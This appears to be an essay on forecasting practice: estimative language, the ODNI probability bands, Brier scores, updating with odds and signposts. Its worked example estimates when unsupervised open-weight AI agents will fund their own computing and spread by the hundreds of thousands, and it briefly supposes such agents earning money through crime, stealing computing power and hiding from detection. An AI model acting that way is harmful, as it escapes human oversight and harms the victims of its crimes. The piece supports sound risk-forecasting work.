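The post calls its scenario "quite plausible in the next few years", and readers will disagree about what "quite plausible" and "the next few years" mean. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a Cold War survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts assigned numbers to 41 expressions, and the policy officers to a shorter list. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common answer.

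"Probably" passed easily, as 90% of analysts put it within 10 points of 75%. "Possibly" failed because only 53% of analysts came close to its most common value, 50%. Most answers were spread between 10% and 80%. Answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. Wark didn't test "plausible", but it is close in meaning to "possible", so it would probably have done badly too.

The respondents didn't agree on "next few years" either. About a fifth took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. If the post's 35% covers five years and the event is equally likely at any time, the chance over two years is only 16%.

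Policy officers also tended to give lower numbers than analysts. Analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90%, and policy officers 80%. The people who write warnings may therefore mean something stronger than their readers understand.

American intelligence agencies now use fixed definitions. They come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issues to all of them:

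| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

By these definitions, an event with a 35% chance is "unlikely". Few readers would guess that the same forecast could also be called "quite plausible". Wark's respondents most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%, so an analyst who followed the directive and wrote only the word would lead many of them to assume too low a number. The bands can also hide large changes. A forecaster who moved from 21% to 44% would still call the event "unlikely", despite having seen evidence about three times as probable if the event was coming as if it was not.

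Writing the number next to the word avoids most of these problems. Some people object that a number suggests more precision than the evidence supports. Only one of Wark's 303 respondents thought none of the expressions had a numerical equivalent, though Wark suspected that many people who disliked numbers had not replied.

ODNI deals with this objection by requiring analysts to state their confidence and the likelihood in separate sentences, because readers might confuse the two. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. A forecaster could write: "There is a 35% chance of this by the end of 2029. Confidence in the estimate is low, because agents that chose their own businesses have had only three days to make money."

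### The 35% sentence rewritten

The post's 35% covers both the agent and the large number of copies that follows. The version below separates the two. Only the 35% comes from the post, and the other numbers are illustrative values consistent with it.

There is a 50% chance that, by December 31, 2029, an open-weight agent told only to make money will cover its computing costs over 30 days without help, averaged over every run started. If one does, there is a 70% chance that security companies will find at least 100,000 such agents running at once by the same date. The chance of both is 35%. These estimates depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish near-frontier weights and on agents continuing to improve at roughly their recent pace. Income from crime counts, and stolen computing counts as a cost at its market price. Three judges, named in advance, will settle disputes. If both events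 happen, the agents have a 20% chance of causing more than $10 billion in documented losses within a year.

The 50% lies between the earlier estimates of about 29% for the strict version and 75% for the loose one. This seems reasonable because the post's agent has to choose its own business, as in the strict version, but only has to cover its computing costs, as in the loose one.

The number of agents can be checked roughly, because security companies have counted more than 100,000 copies of OpenClaw. Agents that hide would be harder to count, which is one reason to appoint judges.

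The statement should also give probabilities for other dates and thresholds:

| Agents running at once | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 | 6% | 17% | 35% |
| At least 1 million | 3% | 9% | 20% |

A table like this makes some mistakes easy to see, because the probability can't fall as the deadline gets later or rise as the threshold gets higher. Readers who disagree about what "a few years" means can each use the column that fits their reading.

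The probability of harm needs its own number because an event can be likely without being very dangerous. When Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, Zvi Mowshowitz took the release more or less for granted but, in *On Kimi K3*, put the chance that people would regret it at about 10% and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2%. In the rewritten forecast, the chance of both the flood and the $10 billion in losses is 7% (0.35 × 0.2). An insurer would care most about the 7%, while a company worried about competition from cheap agents would care more about the 50%.

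ODNI also requires analysts to explain what would follow if a central assumption proved wrong. The most important assumption here is probably that open releases will continue. If China stopped them, the 35% estimate might fall to about 18%.

### How to score it

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

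Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 35% forecast scores 0.42 if the event happens (0.65²) and 0.12 if it doesn't (0.35²). Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Some researchers double the result. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale from 0 to 2, on which the same 35% forecast would score 0.845 or 0.245. Scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same scale.

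Forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they really think. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose the right probability is 35% and a forecaster who knows this says 20% to avoid sounding alarmist. The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, rises from about 0.23 to 0.25. The 0.23 is unavoidable even with the right probability, and the increase of about 0.02 is the penalty for giving the wrong one.

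A single outcome can't show whether 35% was a good forecast. Suppose one person always says 35%, another always says 27%, and 27% is correct. The second person's expected score is better by only 0.0064 per question, while luck changes the difference by about 0.07 on a typical question. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take around 500 unrelated questions. The six probabilities in the table provide more to score, but they will mostly be right or wrong together. A forecaster's record on other questions is therefore better evidence of skill than the result of this one.

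### Revising with odds

New evidence is easiest to handle with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not coming. A probability of 35% corresponds to odds of 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 1.08, a probability of 52% (1.08 / 2.08). Evidence with a ratio of 0.5 halves the odds to 0.27, a probability of 21%.

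To estimate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster compares how likely the evidence would be if the scenario happens and if it doesn't. Suppose the evidence is a report of a trial, completed by the end of 2027, in which an open-weight agent makes a profit over 30 unsupervised days. The chance of such a report might be 40% if the full scenario happens by 2029 and 10% if it doesn't. The ratio is 4, so a report would raise an estimate of 35% to 68%.

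The absence of a report is also evidence, though weaker. Its probability is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, and this ratio of two-thirds lowers the estimate from 35% to 26%.

News that is equally likely whether or not such an agent arrives within a few years shouldn't change the forecast, however dramatic it is. A new model topping a ranking of short coding tasks may be almost this uninformative, because some model has to come first whether or not agents ever become reliable.

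### When nothing happens

The probability in a forecast with a fixed deadline should usually fall as time passes without the event, because there is less time left for it to happen. Suppose the chance is 35% over three years, and the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. The chance that it doesn't happen in three years is 0.65, so the chance that it doesn't happen in a given year is the cube root of that, about 0.866. After one year without the event, two years remain, and the probability is 1 − 0.866², or about 25%.

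If the deadline for "in the next few years" moves forward each year, the author could keep repeating the 35% estimate and never be wrong.

The estimate falls less if the event becomes more likely each year, which is the natural assumption when agents keep improving. If the rate doubles every year, the first of three years carries only a seventh of the total risk and the last carries four-sevenths. A first year without the event is then only weak evidence, because the event was unlikely to happen that early.

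| Rate | At the start | After one uneventful year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| Doubles every year | 35% | 31% | 22% |

The probabilities for 2027 and 2028 in the rewritten forecast also assume a rate that doubles every year.

These calculations assume that nothing has happened. A lack of reports doesn't prove that, because a criminal group with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep quiet. So forecasters should lower their estimate a little less than the table suggests. They should also avoid lowering it twice for the same silence, once because time has passed and again because nobody has reported a profitable trial.

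### A worked case: Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. Axios relied mainly on Arena, a site that ranks models, where Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that a gap usually put at six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

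Mowshowitz thought Axios was wrong. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index was "exactly on the Chinese trend line", and Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind.

A score on the trend line should have changed forecasts very little. Suppose a forecaster was at 35% before the launch. The forecaster gave an 80% chance that the next leading Chinese model would be close to the trend, and a 10% chance each that it would be well above or well below it. A score well above would have raised the forecast to 45%, and one well below would have lowered it to 25%. The average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present one, since otherwise the forecaster should already have changed it. If x is the forecast after a score on the trend:

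0.8x + 0.1 × 45% + 0.1 × 25% = 35%

This gives x = 35%, so the estimate doesn't change. A reader who believed the headline, and treated it as three times as probable if the event was coming, would have raised the estimate from 35% to 62%.

The index score should, if anything, have slightly disappointed people who had seen the launch benchmarks. Before the score was available, scaling01 collected guesses from members of its online community, who expected 158 to 159. scaling01 would have guessed 156 to 157, and the preliminary score was 155.5. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a point in a little less than a month, so the community's guess was about two and a half months too optimistic.

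The lag that scaling01 calculated from the score, 4.4 to 5.3 months, also had precedent. Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 was near the short end of that range, which is mildly good news for open-weight models.

More relevant evidence came a week after the launch, when Kimi K3 succeeded at the 20-hour simulated attack in one of ten runs. The four models that CAISI listed as having done this before were all closed. The result bears directly on long tasks, but one success in ten is far from reliable, and people already expected open-weight models to do this within months. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 seems about right, which raises the estimate from 35% to 39%.

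In another test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. But of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% rather than declining to answer, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6. An agent that works without supervision needs to detect when its answers are uncertain, so these results don't justify raising the estimate much above 39%.

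Small overreactions can add up. Mowshowitz lists ten earlier moments since the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 that could have set off similar excitement. Someone who treated each as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have raised their estimate from 35% to 97%, even though most of those models continued a trend that a good forecast already included.

The lag grows automatically between releases, so the best way to tell whether open-weight models are catching up is to compare the lag at each release. By Raschka's figures, it shrank from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

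### Signposts

Forecasters are less likely to overreact if they decide in advance what would change their minds. The likelihood ratios below are rough judgments, and each row starts from 35%, not from the result of the row above.

| What happens | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, an open-weight agent makes a profit over 30 unsupervised days, with every run counted | 4 | 68% |
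| Researchers document criminals' open-weight agents that pay for their own computing | 3 | 62% |
| By the end of 2027, an independent evaluator finds that an open-weight agent completes 80% of 40-hour tasks | 2 | 52% |
| By the end of 2027, a closed agent makes a profit over 30 unsupervised days | 2 | 52% |
| A leading American laboratory publishes near-frontier weights | 1.1 | 37% |
| A new open-weight model is three to eight months behind | 1 | 35% |
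| Every agent in another three-day business trial loses money | 0.9 | 33% |
| At the end of 2027, no open-weight agent can complete half of 40-hour tasks | 0.5 | 21% |
| China stops open releases of near-frontier models | 0.4 | 18% |

The profitable runs matter most because the ability to earn money is the least certain part of the forecast. A long-task result matters less because open-weight agents will probably become reliable on benchmark tasks before 2030 anyway. It would mainly show that progress is fast, so the same result in 2029 would hardly change the estimate.

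A lag of three to eight months would not change the estimate, because recent measurements already lead us to expect it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length, and Barry found a lag of six to seven months for hacking.

When news affects only one condition, it is often easier to change that condition's probability and recalculate the total. Mozilla noted that in the six weeks before the September edition of its report, a major American laboratory returned to open weights, and Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Both make continued releases more likely. But if a forecaster raised the probability of continued releases from 85% to 90%, the total would rise only from 35% to 37%. Raising it to 100% would bring the total only to 41%.

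Some of these signposts overlap. If an open-weight agent makes a profit for a month, it has probably also become more reliable, so a forecaster who has already multiplied the odds by 4 shouldn't multiply them by another 2 when the reliability result comes out. The second ratio should reflect only what the reliability result adds to the evidence from the profit.

### When a benchmark stops discriminating

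A test stops being useful evidence when good and excellent models get nearly the same score. Suppose a model that will become a reliable agent has a 97% chance of passing a test, and one that won't has a 95% chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. On a harder test, where the chances are 60% and 30%, the ratio is 2. Kimi K3, for example, got close to the maximum on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but Mowshowitz pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7 had already done so. The score therefore showed little beyond a minimum level of ability for Kimi K3.

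This will almost certainly happen to some of the tests in a forecast that runs to 2029, as it did to METR's main test in 2026. Forecasters should therefore name a replacement in advance, or at least a rule for choosing one. For instance, they could specify that if METR no longer reports results for 40-hour tasks, the judges will use the independent test with the most tasks of that length.

Forecasters also need to link the old test to the new one by comparing the scores of models tested on both. For example, METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by as much as two or three months of progress would have. Comparing an old model's score on the old tasks with a new model's score on the new ones would therefore have overstated AI progress.

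Until there is a replacement for a benchmark whose scores are near the maximum, it is usually best to keep the central estimate and widen the range around it. Progress may continue after scores level off, and an agent with a nearly perfect score on short tasks may still be unreliable on long ones. Measures such as profit don't level off in this way because they have no maximum.

### How often to revise

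The best evidence on revising forecasts comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 participants who forecast 481 questions, mostly about world politics. Those who made frequent, small changes were the most accurate. Their average error score was about 0.15, compared with 0.22 for people who made large, infrequent changes. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

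The typical participant made two forecasts per question and changed the estimate by 20 percentage points, while superforecasters made about five and changed it by 11. People who often re-entered the same number were somewhat less accurate than others, so regularly reviewing a forecast and confirming it is not enough.

This doesn't mean forecasters should deliberately make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results with every change reduced by 30%, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger changes. Those who made small changes were accurate mainly because their first forecasts needed little correction. An hour of training led participants to make smaller changes without telling them to. It taught them to start with how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources.

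The tournament's questions were typically open for about three months, and most of the news about them came gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where a few announcements carry most of the information, as in drug trials. The open-weight forecast is subject to both kinds of news. New models and test results arrive every few weeks and should usually move it by a few points, while a Chinese ban or a profitable month-long run would justify a large change that day.

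Forecasters who keep researching may become more certain without becoming more accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked how AI forecasters changed their probabilities while they looked for information. One system's average Brier score on 229 questions improved from 0.200 to 0.160, but hardly changed in the last quarter of its research. A second system became more confident on all three of the study's question sets, but its forecasts improved on only two.

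Reviewing the estimate monthly and after major events seems sufficient for a three-year forecast. ODNI asks analysts to explain how each new judgment differs from the last and what caused the change. A forecaster can do this in a dated log. The entry for Kimi K3 might read: "July 2026, 35% to 39%. First open-weight model to finish the 20-hour simulated attack, once in ten runs, ratio 1.2. Index score on trend, no change."
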